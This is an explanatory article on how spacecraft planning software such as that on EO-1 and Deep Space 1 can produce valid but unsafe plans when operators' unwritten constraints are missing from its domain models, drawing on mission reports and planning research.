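# Unwritten operational constraints missing from spacecraft planning models

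## What planners are told and what operators know

Automated planners are programs that choose and schedule a spacecraft's activities to meet goals within stated constraints. Space agencies have used them for more than thirty years, mostly on the ground. *Challenges in Representing and reasoning with spacecraft operations constraints* (Chien, Tran and colleagues, 2009) lists the Hubble Space Telescope, the Mars Exploration Rovers and Mars Express among the missions that have used them. Deep Space 1 tested a planner on board in 1999, and from 2004 the Earth-imaging satellite Earth Observing-1 (EO-1) relied on one for its routine work.

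Every automated spacecraft planner uses a domain model, a formal description of activities, states, resources and constraints written by people. Operators, who run the spacecraft from day to day, follow those constraints and some others. An unwritten constraint is one of these additional constraints that no document available to the modellers states. A plan can break it while satisfying everything in the domain model.

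In a hypothetical but typical case, an operator writing commands for a camera switches on a heater, waits forty seconds, and then opens the cover. If asked why she waits, she might say that the team has always done it that way, or that the cover once stuck when it was cold. If a planner's domain model fixes only the order of the two commands, nothing in it requires the gap, and closing the gap would free time for other observations. Encoding the wait would take a single line. *FRESH*, a program from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory that tests commands against written rules, supports rules that forbid sending one command within a given number of seconds of another.

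Some operating habits simplify the work rather than protect the hardware. Between images, EO-1's operators used to point the satellite straight down and stop its reaction wheels (the spinning wheels that turn it). Chien and colleagues explain that this was the simplest way to operate but wasted a good deal of time. A software upgrade allowed up to four images in a row without stopping the wheels in between. In simulated weekly schedules, the upgraded planner fitted in an average of 217 scenes, up from 130, mostly because it could schedule two or three on many orbits. An outsider who read only the old commands would have had trouble telling whether this habit was needed to protect the satellite.

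### From a goal to an upload

Suppose scientists want EO-1 to image a volcano. The onboard planner, CASPER, turns this goal into a plan, which is a set of timed activities such as calibrating the instruments, setting the data recorder's mode and taking the image. A second program, SCL, expands the plan into a command sequence, the timed list of low-level commands that the spacecraft executes. One planned activity can need tens or hundreds of these commands. SCL passes them to the flight software, which treats them the same way it treats commands from the ground. *Validating the Autonomous EO-1 Science Agent* (Cichy, Chien and colleagues, 2004) describes this arrangement and the checks between its layers.

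Most missions do the same work on the ground and upload the result. *Preliminary Report on Mission Design and Operations for Critical Events* (Hayden and Tumer, 2005) describes the practice at JPL. During the spacecraft's night, the team generates the next day's commands, validates them and uploads them, then checks the onboard memory for corruption before execution begins. The team reuses validated sequences wherever it can. Any portion containing a command outside the standard sequence counts as non-standard, and the team must simulate it on a testbed, a ground replica of the flight system, unless it has already validated that portion. This practice conflicts with the purpose of planners, which is to find combinations that nobody has sequenced before. Chien and colleagues note that space operations discourage novelty for safety reasons, and that most planning in the field schedules many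 combinations of familiar sequences.

The planner uses the domain model at the first step, to determine what may happen and when. EO-1's model limited the recorder to 63 files and the Hyperion imager to 19 minutes of continuous operation, because the imager would overheat if left on longer. It also required an instrument cover to be in a certain position for certain activities. A plan is valid if it violates none of the constraints in the model, even if it violates constraints outside it. SCL had its own model, and the EO-1 team generated some of SCL's checks automatically from CASPER's constraints. This kept the two models consistent, but a constraint missing from CASPER's model could not be carried into SCL's automatically.

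The planner uses only the encoded constraint and ignores the text around it. For example, Cichy and colleagues print the model's entry for calibrating Hyperion. Their text and the comment in the code both call for an open cover, but the constraint below the comment requires the value "closed". This may be a slip in the printed sample or a quirk in how that variable names its states; the paper does not mention the discrepancy. A human reader would ask about it, but CASPER would schedule calibrations for times when the variable read "closed".

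Modellers also leave some constraints out on purpose. For the 2009 upgrade, preliminary analysis suggested that electrical power would not limit EO-1 even at 150 images a week, so the team left power out of the model and planned to monitor it in flight, with further analysis if necessary. Modellers cannot monitor an unwritten constraint in this way, because they do not know that it exists.

### Rules, exceptions and checks

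Operators write down most of their limits. A flight rule is a written, approved rule on how a spacecraft may be operated, and NASA asks missions in its guidance to put operational constraints into their procedures and flight rules. One flight rule for the Mars Exploration Rovers barred driving after dark or before 08:10. According to JPL, flight rules typically record problems that engineers found in development and never fully fixed, design quirks that the project accepted, and other ways the team does not want to operate the spacecraft. A mission can have hundreds to thousands of them.

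A workaround is an operating rule that a team adopts because a system behaves differently from its intended design. Barreiro, Chachere and colleagues trace workarounds to software bugs, hardware anomalies and design defects in *Constraint and Flight Rule Management for Space Mission Operations*. One example, from the rover material in Hayden and Tumer, is driving backwards to reduce strain on a bad front wheel. A modeller could not derive that rule from the rover's design documents, which describe six working wheels.

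A waiver is formal permission to depart from a written rule in a stated case, often under conditions. At JPL, the operations team's manager approves any flight rule waivers that a critical sequence needs. For example, a waiver might let a rover drive for ten minutes after sunset on one named day, provided that its motors are still warm. The written rule against driving in the dark would not change.

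A plan checker is a program that tests a finished plan or command sequence against rules or a simulation. *FRESH*, one of the simpler ones, scans commands like a spelling checker, without simulating their effects. If a rule forbids a command during a certain condition and that command isn't in the day's load, *FRESH* dismisses the rule. On a mission with thousands of rules, this typically leaves 20 to 50 rules for people to judge.

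The last barrier is fault protection, the onboard software that rejects dangerous commands or puts the spacecraft in a protective state. If a sequence turned EO-1's instruments towards the sun, fault protection would abort the turn. It also compares measurements with thresholds. When the battery's charge fell below 85 per cent, EO-1 issued a message, and below 70 per cent it began shutting equipment down. Cichy and colleagues warn that fault protection is not foolproof and that nobody should command a spacecraft into a hazard trusting it to prevent damage. Part of the reason is that it covers only the hazards that somebody foresaw and the project could afford to monitor. Hayden and Tumer report that development effort and money limited the number of monitors on EO-1.

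### How constraints go missing

Plan checkers and fault protection, like the domain model, contain only what someone put into them. The missing constraints are mainly informal practices, lessons that individuals learned from faults but did not pass on, and rules that a waiver has changed.

Informal practice is the hardest to notice because it often takes place before the planner runs. EO-1's operations team chose which image requests to submit, and it held back several high-priority scenes that it believed would conflict. Chien and colleagues found this while measuring the performance of their new scheduler. Most of the extra images it scheduled were of low priority, which they attributed to the team's filtering. The filtering did not endanger the satellite, but it made the planner's problems easier, so the planner's good record was partly due to the operators. If the operators leave and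 the filtering stops, the planner will start to receive combinations of requests that it has seldom handled, and any limits the operators had in mind when they filtered will be lost.

When something breaks, a few people work out why and operate differently from then on, but the lesson may not spread unless they share it. Among the sources of constraints for human spaceflight, Barreiro and colleagues count the experience of controllers and crews "as documented" in technical forums, training sessions and meetings after a mission. That list leaves out experience that nobody raised in those settings. Even when a lesson becomes a rule, constraint documents generally omit its context and full rationale, so later staff have difficulty judging the rule when conditions change. Reused commands carry the same risk. *Command Errors*, a page of software documentation on operations, advises that approval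 to reuse a command file should include a description of the conditions in which the file is safe or unsafe.

EO-1 had a fault of this kind in July 2004, when the onboard software failed to start a scheduled transmission to the ground. *Safe Agents in Space* (Tran, Chien and colleagues, 2005) traces the fault to SCL's model, which required correct current and voltage readings before the transceiver could be switched on. Those readings are meaningful only once the transceiver is on. The testbed had no transceiver, and its simulated readings were always at the "on" level, so testing could not reveal the error. The team deleted the constraint. The engineers published the lesson, but the model does not record why the constraint is missing, so a newcomer working from the component's specifications could reasonably put it back.

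Waivers and other approved exceptions can make the rules in force differ from the written ones. EO-1 had a monitor that tripped when the instrument covers were open and the satellite began to turn towards the sun. That turn is harmless in the Earth's shadow, and Hayden and Tumer describe how operators disabled the monitor for a necessary manoeuvre there and enabled it again afterwards. They do not call this a waiver, but like a waiver it allowed a prohibited action in a specific case, under a set condition. EO-1's modellers consulted the lists of fault monitors because they reasoned that acceptable operations should not trip any. A model built only from those lists would forbid this safe manoeuvre and lose some efficiency, while one built only from past command sequences might allow the turn with the covers open at any time, which could destroy the instruments. The modeller needs to know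 that the exception applies only in shadow, and the operators may be the only people who remember that.

### Unrecorded knowledge and tacit knowledge

The operator could easily write down the forty seconds, but she knows other things that she could not write down, at least not in a form another person could use. Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, built *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) on the observation that "we can know more than we can tell". His standard example was recognising a face. People can reliably pick out a face they know among thousands, but they cannot say how they do it. Tacit knowledge in this sense is knowledge that people use but find hard to state.

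The sociologist Harry Collins, in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), used "tacit" more broadly than Polanyi. He included relational tacit knowledge, which people could pass on but do not, because they are keeping it secret, do not realise that the other person lacks it, or do not know that it matters. He had found a case similar to the operator's pause in his earlier fieldwork among laser builders. Some of them had laid out their apparatus so that one electrical lead was short, without knowing that the laser would not work otherwise, and people who copied the published design with a longer lead failed. For spacecraft it is more useful to keep "tacit" for Polanyi's narrower sense and call the rest unrecorded, because the two need different remedies.

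Unrecorded knowledge can be recovered by interviewing the operators, searching old anomaly reports, or asking why two commands always appear forty seconds apart. Tacit knowledge is harder to recover, because an interview may produce a confident answer that is wrong or incomplete. Reading a screen of alarms probably depends on tacit knowledge. EO-1's monitors did not identify root causes, and a single power failure could set off a great many of them at once. According to Hayden and Tumer, operators could not understand the display at a glance unless they knew it very well. Adding lines to the domain model will capture some of this skill at best. A team can also pass it on by having newcomers work beside experienced people, or it can leave the decision with a person.

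The border is blurred in practice. The 20 to 50 rules that *FRESH* leaves to people are all written down, but the program has no way to check whether their conditions hold, such as whether some rare and peculiar event happened that day. JPL notes that people can often settle this quickly because they know the situation, while rare corner cases greatly increase the work of coding it. Each case could probably be put into words, but nobody has time to do that for all of them in advance, and the effect on the planner is much the same as if it were impossible.

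Computer scientists met this difficulty well before they built planners for spacecraft. The expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s imitated a specialist's judgement by applying hundreds of if-then rules. The best known, MYCIN, recommended treatment for blood infections. The slow part of building these systems was knowledge acquisition, which meant putting what experts knew and documents contained into a form that a program could use. An engineer interviewed the specialist, wrote rules, ran them on cases and brought back the wrong answers. The specialist then remembered an exception that had seemed too obvious to mention. Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford University, who led much of this research, called knowledge acquisition the bottleneck of the field, and the problem became known as the "knowledge-acquisition bottleneck". This method reveals a missing rule only if someone happens to run a case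 that needs it.

Spacecraft modellers start with better documents than most builders of expert systems had, but acquiring knowledge is still a bottleneck. On the human spaceflight missions that Barreiro and colleagues studied, flight controllers read the approved constraints and configured their planning tools by hand, which the researchers call inefficient and error prone. EO-1's modellers read operations documents and engineering reports, and took spreadsheets of timing constraints from the operators. Spacecraft engineers and operators with three years of flight experience then reviewed the models with them around a table. Even so, when Tran and colleagues sorted the anomalies that had occurred on board, model errors were the most common type.

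## How a plan can pass the model's checks and still be unsafe

A constraint missing from a domain model lets the planner accept something harmful, and the resulting plan looks like any other valid plan. Operators tend to notice a false constraint, such as the one that stopped EO-1's transmission in July 2004, because the software blocks something harmless that they wanted to happen.

### Valid plans and safe plans

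A plan is safe if it satisfies every constraint needed to avoid endangering the spacecraft, whether or not anyone has written that constraint down. A plan is valid if it satisfies every constraint in the domain model. Suppose the model contains only constraints that are needed for safety, but omits some of them. Then every safe plan is valid, because it satisfies all the needed constraints, including those in the model. But a valid plan can be unsafe because it breaks an omitted constraint, unless the constraints in the model happen to imply all the omitted ones.

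Garland and Lesh (2002), in *Plan Evaluation with Incomplete Action Descriptions*, assume that the planner's description of its actions is correct but incomplete. Real models usually contain some false constraints as well. A planner using such a model rejects some safe plans because of the false constraints and accepts some unsafe ones because of the missing constraints.

Missions want more images or more driving from the same hours, so planners search for valid plans with high scores. The danger therefore doesn't depend only on what share of the valid plans is safe, as it would if the planner chose one at random. Let S be the highest score that any safe plan can reach. If the planner finds a valid plan that scores more than S, that plan must be unsafe. Because it is valid, it satisfies every constraint in M, so it must break a constraint in T that is missing from M.

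The best valid plan scores at least S, the score of the best safe plan, because the best safe plan is also valid. If the two scores are equal, the planner may return a safe plan or an unsafe one with the same score. If the best valid plan scores higher, a planner that finds the optimum will always return an unsafe plan. The planner may go years without breaking a missing constraint if obeying it doesn't lower the score, but once it searches well enough, it will probably break one that reduces observing time. A weaker planner that stops at the first acceptable plan may never find one that scores above S, so a better search algorithm can make a planner dangerous without any change to the model.

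A high score does not prove that anything is wrong, because operators' own schedules are rarely the best that could be safely flown. EO-1's upgraded planner scheduled many more scenes for a legitimate reason, but a planner that left out a necessary pause could show a similar increase.

### Six recordings in an hour

Suppose an instrument makes ten-minute recordings in a 60-minute window. The operators always leave five minutes between recordings. They have never written this down, and perhaps only one of them remembers that the electronics need to cool. The domain model contains the recording length, the window length and a ban on overlaps.

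With the gaps, n recordings take 10n + 5(n − 1) minutes. Four take 55 minutes and five take 70, so at most four fit. The model allows six, laid end to end with no idle time. A planner that maximises the number of recordings will return six, and its plan will break the operators' rule at all five boundaries. Cutting one recording would still leave only ten idle minutes for four boundaries, so at most two of them could have a full gap.

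With three recordings, a plan might satisfy the rule by chance. Suppose the planner places the recordings at random, with every non-overlapping arrangement equally likely. The recordings fill 30 minutes of the hour and leave 30 idle. If we remove the recordings and join the idle time together, each recording becomes a point on a 30-minute line. The plan satisfies the rule if neighbouring points are at least five minutes apart. Reserving five minutes for each of the two gaps leaves 20 minutes in which to place the three points, so the probability is (20/30)^3, or about 0.30. The same reasoning gives the other rows.

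| Recordings | Idle minutes | Chance that random placement respects every gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 1 (there are no gaps to respect) |
| 2 | 40 | 0.77 |
| 3 | 30 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 20 | 0.004 |
| 5 | 10 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 |

Capping the planner at four recordings would help little unless someone also encoded the minimum gap between them. Safe plans with four recordings exist, but random placement finds one only about once in 256 attempts. With two recordings, random placement leaves an acceptable gap about three times in four, so a team that tested the planner on two might conclude that the model was sound. Real planners don't usually place activities at random, and one that starts every activity as early as possible would break the gap rule with as few as two recordings.

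### Checking a plan against its own model

Whether a plan checker would catch the six-recording plan depends on where its rules came from. Feather and Smith's *Automatic Generation of Test Oracles* (1999) describes a checker that two JPL engineers built for the planner on Deep Space 1. It loaded each finished plan into a database and ran one query for each constraint. The planner had over 200 constraints, and the engineers expected them to grow and change, so they wrote a translator that automatically turned the planner's own constraints into queries. A typical plan took about two minutes to check. The checker also reported why each constraint held, for example by listing the idle period that followed each period of engine thrust.

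A checker built this way from the recording model would pass the six-recording plan. It would confirm that each recording lasts ten minutes, that none overlap and that the last one ends on time. It would have no query about the gaps between recordings, because the model contains no constraint on them to translate. The planner searches for plans that satisfy M, and the checker tests whether they satisfy M, so a pass mainly shows that the planner worked correctly. That is still useful to confirm, because planners can have defects. Smith, Feather and Muscettola (2000), in *Challenges and Methods in Testing the Remote Agent Planner*, count 57 defects in the planning engine among those found during testing and development.

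A mathematical proof has the same limitation. Unlike tests, which sample a few of the possible inputs, a proof could in principle show that the planner returns only valid plans for every input. But it would still only show that the plans satisfy the model. Smith and colleagues write that "there is little point in validating the model against itself".

As a remedy, the planning team wrote a second specification, a small set of requirements in formal logic, and spacecraft engineers reviewed English versions of them. A plan that passes both checks can still break a true constraint, but only if that constraint is missing from both the model and the requirements. The second specification therefore adds protection only where it contains something that the model lacks. The team acknowledged that the requirements might also be incomplete, or that the English might not match the logic, and called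 for methods to deal with both weaknesses.

Smith also wrote some queries by hand because the planner's language was restrictive. Modellers sometimes had to split one constraint into several pieces that the planner would accept, but the database language could often express the original in a single query. If the pieces did not fully capture the original constraint, a plan could satisfy all of them and still fail the query. This method can recover a constraint that was lost when modellers rewrote it for the planner, but only if somebody already knew the constraint.

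The value of a second check also depends on how independent it is of the first. Suppose two teams each have a one in ten chance of leaving out a particular constraint. If their omissions are independent, both will leave it out one time in a hundred. If both teams work from the same documents and would miss the constraint for the same reason, the chance stays at one in ten. Unwritten constraints are the worst case, because they are missing from the documents both teams use. To reveal them, a check has to draw on something else, such as the hardware, the operators' memories or the commands they used to send. EO-1's modellers, for example, compared the planner's command sequences with earlier ones. Testbeds are only partly independent, because people build them from what they know about the spacecraft, and EO-1's testbed could not reveal the transceiver fault.

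Smith and colleagues report that Deep Space 1's planner showed no faults during its flight experiment, although they had no objective measure of its reliability. EO-1 lost a transmission because of a false constraint, not a missing one. Feather and Smith illustrate the danger of bad commands with the loss of contact with the solar observatory SOHO in June 1998, but that incident involved preprogrammed command sequences, not an automated planner. None of these cases involved a spacecraft damaged because its planner lacked a constraint.

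A good flight record is weak evidence that a model is complete, because breaking a constraint often does no harm. Suppose an instrument cover has a one-in-fifty chance of sticking each time it is opened before it has warmed. A planner that leaves out the wait for warming still has about a two-in-three chance of getting through twenty openings without the cover sticking.

### The qualification problem

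Modellers cannot avoid all this by listing every condition that matters. The computer scientist John McCarthy explained why in a paper on common-sense reasoning, *Circumscription* (1980), using the example of crossing a river in a rowboat. The oars and rowlocks must be present, unbroken and the right size for each other. One can add more requirements until the rule for using a boat is almost impossible to apply, and somebody will still think of another. McCarthy called this the qualification problem. Opening an instrument cover raises the same problem. The heater must have been on long enough and the sun must be out of view, but the motor must also have power, the hinge must be free of debris, and so on.

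People assume that nothing will go wrong unless they have a reason to think otherwise. McCarthy imagined giving someone the puzzle in which three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a boat that holds two. The solver proposes walking to a bridge upstream, then using a helicopter, since the puzzle rules out neither. When he hears the intended solution, he objects that the boat might leak. He has broken no stated rule, but everyone else understands that the puzzle mentions everything that matters.

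Circumscription is McCarthy's formal version of that understanding. Given a set of facts, it lets a program conclude that the only things with a certain property are those that the facts require to have it. If the property is "prevents the use of the boat" and the facts imply no such obstacle, the program concludes that the boat is usable. Adding the fact that the boat leaks overturns this conclusion. Logicians call such reasoning non-monotonic because a new premise can remove a conclusion, which never happens in ordinary logic.

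A planner that treats the conditions in its domain model as the only ones relies on the same kind of assumption as someone solving the missionaries and cannibals puzzle. The puzzle's conventions guarantee that assumption, but McCarthy pointed out that someone who met the six travellers on a real riverbank would have to treat it as a hypothesis. Similarly, a spacecraft plan can be proved valid against the model, but it is a conjecture that the model includes every condition needed for safety. McCarthy added that a cautious program might look for further facts before acting on such a conjecture.

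He also thought that probabilities would not avoid the difficulty. People settle on the normal reading of the puzzle before they consider bridges or sea monsters, so they never list the possibilities to which they would assign probabilities. A modeller can reasonably reserve some probability for "something we have not thought of", but that alone does not tell the planner which of two plans to prefer.

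### Planning with an incomplete model

Garland and Lesh found a way to make such a catch-all useful. Their program works backwards through a finished plan and counts its risks. One risk is that an action has an unlisted precondition that will be false when the action runs. Another is that an action has an unlisted effect that undoes something a later action needs. Domain experts can cancel risks by declaring, for instance, that an action's list of preconditions is complete. The planner generates several plans and prefers one with fewer risks. Garland and Lesh prove that a plan with no risks will succeed if the descriptions and the experts' declarations are true.

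Researchers tested the method on artificial problems in which they had hidden some preconditions and effects from the planner. In one experiment, the program chose among different orderings of the same seven actions. About 77 per cent of all the plans achieved their goals, compared with about 88 per cent of the plans in the least risky tenth. In another experiment, where each of ten steps offered a choice of two actions, the success rate rose from about 75 to 85 per cent.

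These gains depend on how the problems were built. When Garland and Lesh first hid a few details of standard planning problems, almost none of the plans worked, so they generated new problems in which 65 to 85 per cent of plans would work. They also hid details at random and did not reward plans for exploiting the missing details, whereas a planner that maximises recordings would be rewarded for doing so.

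The method's risk count would be the same for four recordings back to back, which is unsafe, as for four with gaps between them, which is safe, because the method looks at the order of actions and ignores the time between them. If the modeller represented each pause as an action, the safer plan could appear riskier. An engineer who did not know about the required gap might also declare the model's description of the recording action complete, which would cancel the warning about unlisted preconditions.

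Nguyen, Kambhampati and Do take another approach in *Synthesizing Robust Plans under Incomplete Domain Models* (2013). A modeller lists preconditions and effects that an action might have, and gives each a weight for how likely it is to be real. Each possibility is either real or not, so K of them give 2^K candidate models. Ten give 1,024, and twenty give more than a million. If the possibilities are independent, the probability of a candidate model is found by multiplying the weights of the possibilities it includes by one minus the weight of each possibility it leaves out. The robustness of a plan is the total probability of the candidate models in which it works.

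Their worked example is a two-action plan with three uncertain details. The first action achieves the goal, but it may need a condition that does not hold at the start. The second may achieve the goal too. The third uncertainty is whether the second action has a certain side effect, which makes no difference to the outcome. The plan fails in two of the eight candidate models, those where the first action needs the absent condition and the second does not achieve the goal. If all eight are equally likely, the robustness is 3/4. If the modeller is 90 per cent sure that the first action needs the condition, the plan fails with probability 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, and its robustness drops to 0.55.

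This calculation assumes that an action attempted without its preconditions has no effect and the plan continues. That is reasonable for a robot whose gripper fails to lift a heavy ball, or for a spacecraft if fault protection rejects the command, but not for a cover that jams. If such an attempt counts as failure of the plan, the example plan's robustness is 0.5 with equal weights and 0.1 in the 90 per cent case. Nguyen and colleagues reject this stricter rule because they want plans that can reach the goal despite a failed action. A flight team worried about damage would probably have to adopt the stricter rule for at least some commands.

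Computing robustness is also hard. Even when the candidate models are equally likely, the problem is complete for #P, a class of counting problems, so it is at least as hard as any NP-complete problem. The 2013 experiments included a toy problem with two satellites whose lenses might be made of faulty materials. The planner improved its chances by taking the same image with instruments made of different materials. With four suspect materials, which gave 16 candidate models, a ten-action plan reached a robustness of 0.4. Reaching 0.7 took 53 actions, and the planner needed nearly eight minutes to find the plan. With five materials, it found no plan at that level within its 15-minute limit, although one existed. *Robust planning with incomplete domain models* (Nguyen, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2017) reports that a different search method, used in a planner called PISA, works well on much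 larger problems.

Both versions still need somebody to list the possibilities first. The 2013 paper assumes that any condition missing from an action's lists does not affect that action. Suppose the modeller of the recording example suspects that a gap may be necessary and gives it a weight of 0.3. Six recordings back to back then have a robustness of 0.7, four with proper gaps have a robustness of 1, and a planner that requires at least 0.9 will reject the six. If the modeller doesn't know that a gap may be necessary, both plans have a robustness of 1 and the planner will choose the six. Nguyen, Kambhampati and Do were not writing mainly about spacecraft, and they give NASA mission planning as an example of a domain where building a detailed model is both necessary and feasible.

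Some researchers have tried to get the candidates from other sources. *Domain Concretization from Examples* (2020) generates weighted candidate models from examples and then searches for the plan most likely to succeed across them. Conductor, a planning tool that Bryce, Bonasso and colleagues present in *In-Situ Domain Modeling with Fact Routes*, keeps several interpretations of an incomplete model, revises them as the user edits a plan, and prompts the user about conditions that a step may need. They tried it on part of a spacewalk procedure. Asking users can reveal constraints, but they can confirm only what they know. Examples can contain habits that nobody thought to mention. If the operators' old schedules always show five minutes between recordings, a program designed to analyze timing could propose the gap as a candidate, but it could not determine from the schedules alone whether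 the instrument needs the gap.

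## Deep Space 1: modelling a spacecraft before anyone had flown it

Deep Space 1 was a NASA probe that tested new technology in flight. It carried an ion engine and the Remote Agent, software that could plan and carry out the spacecraft's activities without step-by-step commands from the ground. Work on the Remote Agent began in May 1995, the probe launched in October 1998, and the software first took control in May 1999. Until the last few months of this work, the modellers had nobody to ask how Deep Space 1 behaved in flight, and its software and operating procedures kept changing.

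The Remote Agent had three main parts, each with its own model. The planner turned goals into plans. The executive carried out the plans by sending commands to the flight software, and a diagnostic program worked out the state of the hardware from sensor readings.

### Where the knowledge came from

In *Knowledge acquisition for the onboard planner of an autonomous spacecraft*, published two years before the flight, Smith, Rajan and Muscettola (1997) described fitting the planner into a large software project on a compressed schedule. They judged their planning framework adequate for the mission but found open problems in the methods and tools for acquiring and validating knowledge. After the flight, Bernard, Dorais and colleagues (2000) assessed their own work in a fuller account, *Remote Agent Experiment*.

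The modellers were artificial intelligence researchers from JPL and NASA's Ames Research Center, working with JPL's spacecraft engineers. They learned much of what they knew about the spacecraft while they belonged to the flight software team, from December 1995 to April 1997. In March 1997 the project rebuilt its flight software around that of Mars Pathfinder and cut the Remote Agent back to an experiment of at most six days. It also told the modellers to minimize contact with the flight team. Apart from settling software interfaces in late 1997, the two teams had no significant dealings until February 1999, when the flight team had been flying the probe for four months.

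The modellers wrote constraints in a special-purpose language that represented each subsystem as a timeline of activities and states. The entry for thrusting with the ion engine required 2,416 watts of power, a constant pointing direction, and a period of engine standby immediately before and after. Some other facts came from outside the model. The navigation software supplied the asteroids to photograph, the attitude control software supplied the duration of each turn, and the operations team supplied a forecast of the available solar power. These facts could change late without anyone editing the model, but only because the designers had foreseen that the planner would need them.

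Three groups each modelled every subsystem for their own component of the Remote Agent, one of which was the planner. Anyone who wanted to know how the Remote Agent handled the camera had to ask three people. Bernard and colleagues later recommended organising such teams by subsystem. They also warned that people building different parts of a model might make conflicting assumptions without stating them.

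Bernard and colleagues argue that abstract models like theirs need little adjustment as engineers learn more about the hardware. For a year and a half from April 1997, they changed the planner's model only to make the search more efficient, not to reflect new knowledge of the spacecraft. But that whole period fell within the time of minimal contact, when new knowledge had few ways to reach them, so a model with unnoticed omissions would have looked just as stable.

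The designers expected operators to have knowledge that the software lacked. Pell, Sawyer and colleagues explain in *Mission Operations with an Autonomous Agent* that the first prototype was meant to automate as much as possible. When the team began working with ground operators, it added ways for them to update the models and parameters, or to report a faulty sensor. These additions help only when the operators realise that the model needs correcting.

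### The camera switch

In March 1999 the project objected to two parts of the Remote Agent's six-day plan. The plan called for about four days of thrust, but the probe needed only about 12 hours to stay on course for an asteroid encounter in July. The plan also switched the camera off three times, which worried the project because of possible thermal effects. In *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment*, Nayak, Bernard and colleagues describe both as new operating constraints that forced a late redesign.

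The camera restriction is the clearest case on Deep Space 1 of a constraint missing from the planner's model. It emerged about two months before the experiment, when people who knew the spacecraft looked at a specific plan. An engineer may have known of the risk for years without mentioning it, or the flight team may have only just recognised it.

The team dealt with it through the test scenario. The original six-day scenario included a simulated fault in which the camera's switch appeared to be stuck on. In a new two-day scenario, the team left this fault in place throughout, so the Remote Agent could never turn the camera off. During the flight, the fault caused the software to replace its first plan, which had evidently still included switching the camera off. The restriction therefore depended on the simulated fault, and would have lapsed if someone had removed it without knowing its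 second purpose.

One of the experiment's stated objectives was to adapt the models and scenarios to late constraints. The team adapted the scenarios, but Bernard and colleagues report that they could not encode late changes in the model because each one meant repeating many tests. In some cases they introduced a flight rule to keep the spacecraft out of a situation that the model handled badly, so people had to enforce a constraint that was missing from the model.

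From January 1999, a board reviewed every proposed software change. It rejected 18 of 66, including six of the last ten, because there was no longer time to test them thoroughly. Often the board kept a known fault and restricted the scenario so that the fault would not matter. The Remote Agent effort cost $8 million, $3 million of it after April 1997, but the published breakdown does not show how much was spent on acquiring knowledge.

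### Testing the planner

Smith and colleagues report testing the planner on 289 cases, although the sets they list add up to 267, and Bernard and colleagues give about 269. The testers described each planning problem by 20 parameters, such as the start time, thrust level and length of turns, and picked a few values for each. Trying every combination was impossible, so they generated 126 cases that together covered every pair of values from different parameters. Another 119 cases each changed one value in a problem that the planner could solve, which made the cause of a failure easier to find. The remaining 22 tested the planner's connections to other software.

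A round of testing took nearly six working weeks. Running the cases took only about half a day, while more than half the effort went into updating and debugging the tests after the planner's inputs changed, sometimes without documentation. By the end, testing and development had found 193 defects in the planner.

| Kind of defect | Found by the 245 systematic cases | Found by other tests or during development | Total |
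|---|---|---|---|
| No plan within the time limit | 32 | 1 | 33 |
| Incorrect plan | 42 | 9 | 51 |
| Interface with other software | 28 | 24 | 52 |
| Planning engine | 27 | 30 | 57 |

These categories do not show how many defects were in the domain model. Bernard and colleagues counted 233 problem reports about the planner and attributed about 45 per cent of them, or roughly 105, to the model and fewer than 10 per cent to the planning engine. The engine's share in the table is 30 per cent, so the two counts must have used different definitions. A large minority of the planner's problems probably involved the model, but neither count separates missing constraints from constraints that were wrong or made the search too slow.

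The tester also chose many of the parameter values by intuition. The longest turn he tried took 20 minutes, but real turns could take more than an hour. By luck, the team also found a fault that depended on the combination of the engine's start-up time, the length of a turn and the time until the next photographs. Testing every pair of values could not reliably catch a fault that depended on three.

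Most of the planner problems found in 1999 were failures to produce a plan in time. The two-day scenario made them worse by removing the idle time between activities. For a final set of tests, the team worked out 25 moments at which a new plan would have to take a different form, and ran 88 cases around them. These tests revealed two more faults and showed that the planner would fail for about 0.5 per cent of possible start times, so the team prepared procedures for such a failure.

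### What the plan checker could reveal

The team's plan checker tested each plan against the model and the separate written requirements. It identified the offending activities, which made incorrect plans quicker to diagnose than failures to produce a plan. But it could not have flagged the camera being switched off unless someone had already written a requirement about it.

Even when the checker contained a constraint, a plan could pass without fully testing it. A rule about every period of thrust holds trivially in a plan with no thrust, so Feather and Smith made the checker report such cases separately. Some constraints extended past the end of a plan, and the checker listed what remained to be tested in the next one. In an early version of the planner, a few constraints depended on information missing from the plans. The checker then tried each alternative, accepted the plan if any held,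 and reported what the missing information would have to be.

Feather had to learn about the planner as he built the checker. He was not an expert on it, he had no complete specification of its language, and the experts had little time for him. He ran the checker on plans they had already approved. If it reported many violations, he assumed he had misunderstood something, narrowed down the cause and asked a specific question. This worked well when the checker was too strict, but when it was too lenient it reported nothing, so he had no reason to ask. To find such cases, he put deliberate errors into good plans, though he could do that only for errors he had thought of.

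Subsystem engineers also read the commands that the Remote Agent issued in its standard scenarios. Unlike the checker, an engineer can object to a command that no written rule forbids. But reading takes time, and the engineers reviewed only these scenarios, not the hundreds of variations that the team tested automatically.

### The flight in May 1999

An unrelated fault put Deep Space 1 into a protective state on 6 May and left only one week for the experiment. The two-day scenario began on Monday 17 May. The planner was soon searching differently than it had in ground rehearsals, which worried its developers. The cause was a file of asteroid targets that differed between the spacecraft and the ground testbed, so the planner was solving a slightly different problem. It still produced a correct plan.

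At about seven the next morning, the team noticed that the Remote Agent had not switched off the ion engine when it should have. The plan had stopped advancing, though the spacecraft did not appear to be in danger. The controllers collected data and then ended the run, with about 70 per cent of the experiment's objectives met.

The team found the cause that afternoon. The executive ran several threads, parts of a program that operate at the same time. Its code lacked a critical section, a safeguard that stops one thread from interfering while another completes a set of steps. In most runs the threads acted in a harmless order, but in flight their order left them deadlocked, each waiting for a signal from the other. Nicola Muscettola, one of the planner's developers, told the journalist John McHale that about 3,000 runs on the ground had never produced this fault.

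A fault in the executive's code caused the deadlock, not a missing operating constraint. The plan included switching off the engine, but the executive failed to carry out that step, so even a perfect domain model would not have prevented the deadlock. Bernard and colleagues concluded that developers should use mathematical methods to verify such code. These methods could have caught the deadlock, but they would not have helped with the camera.

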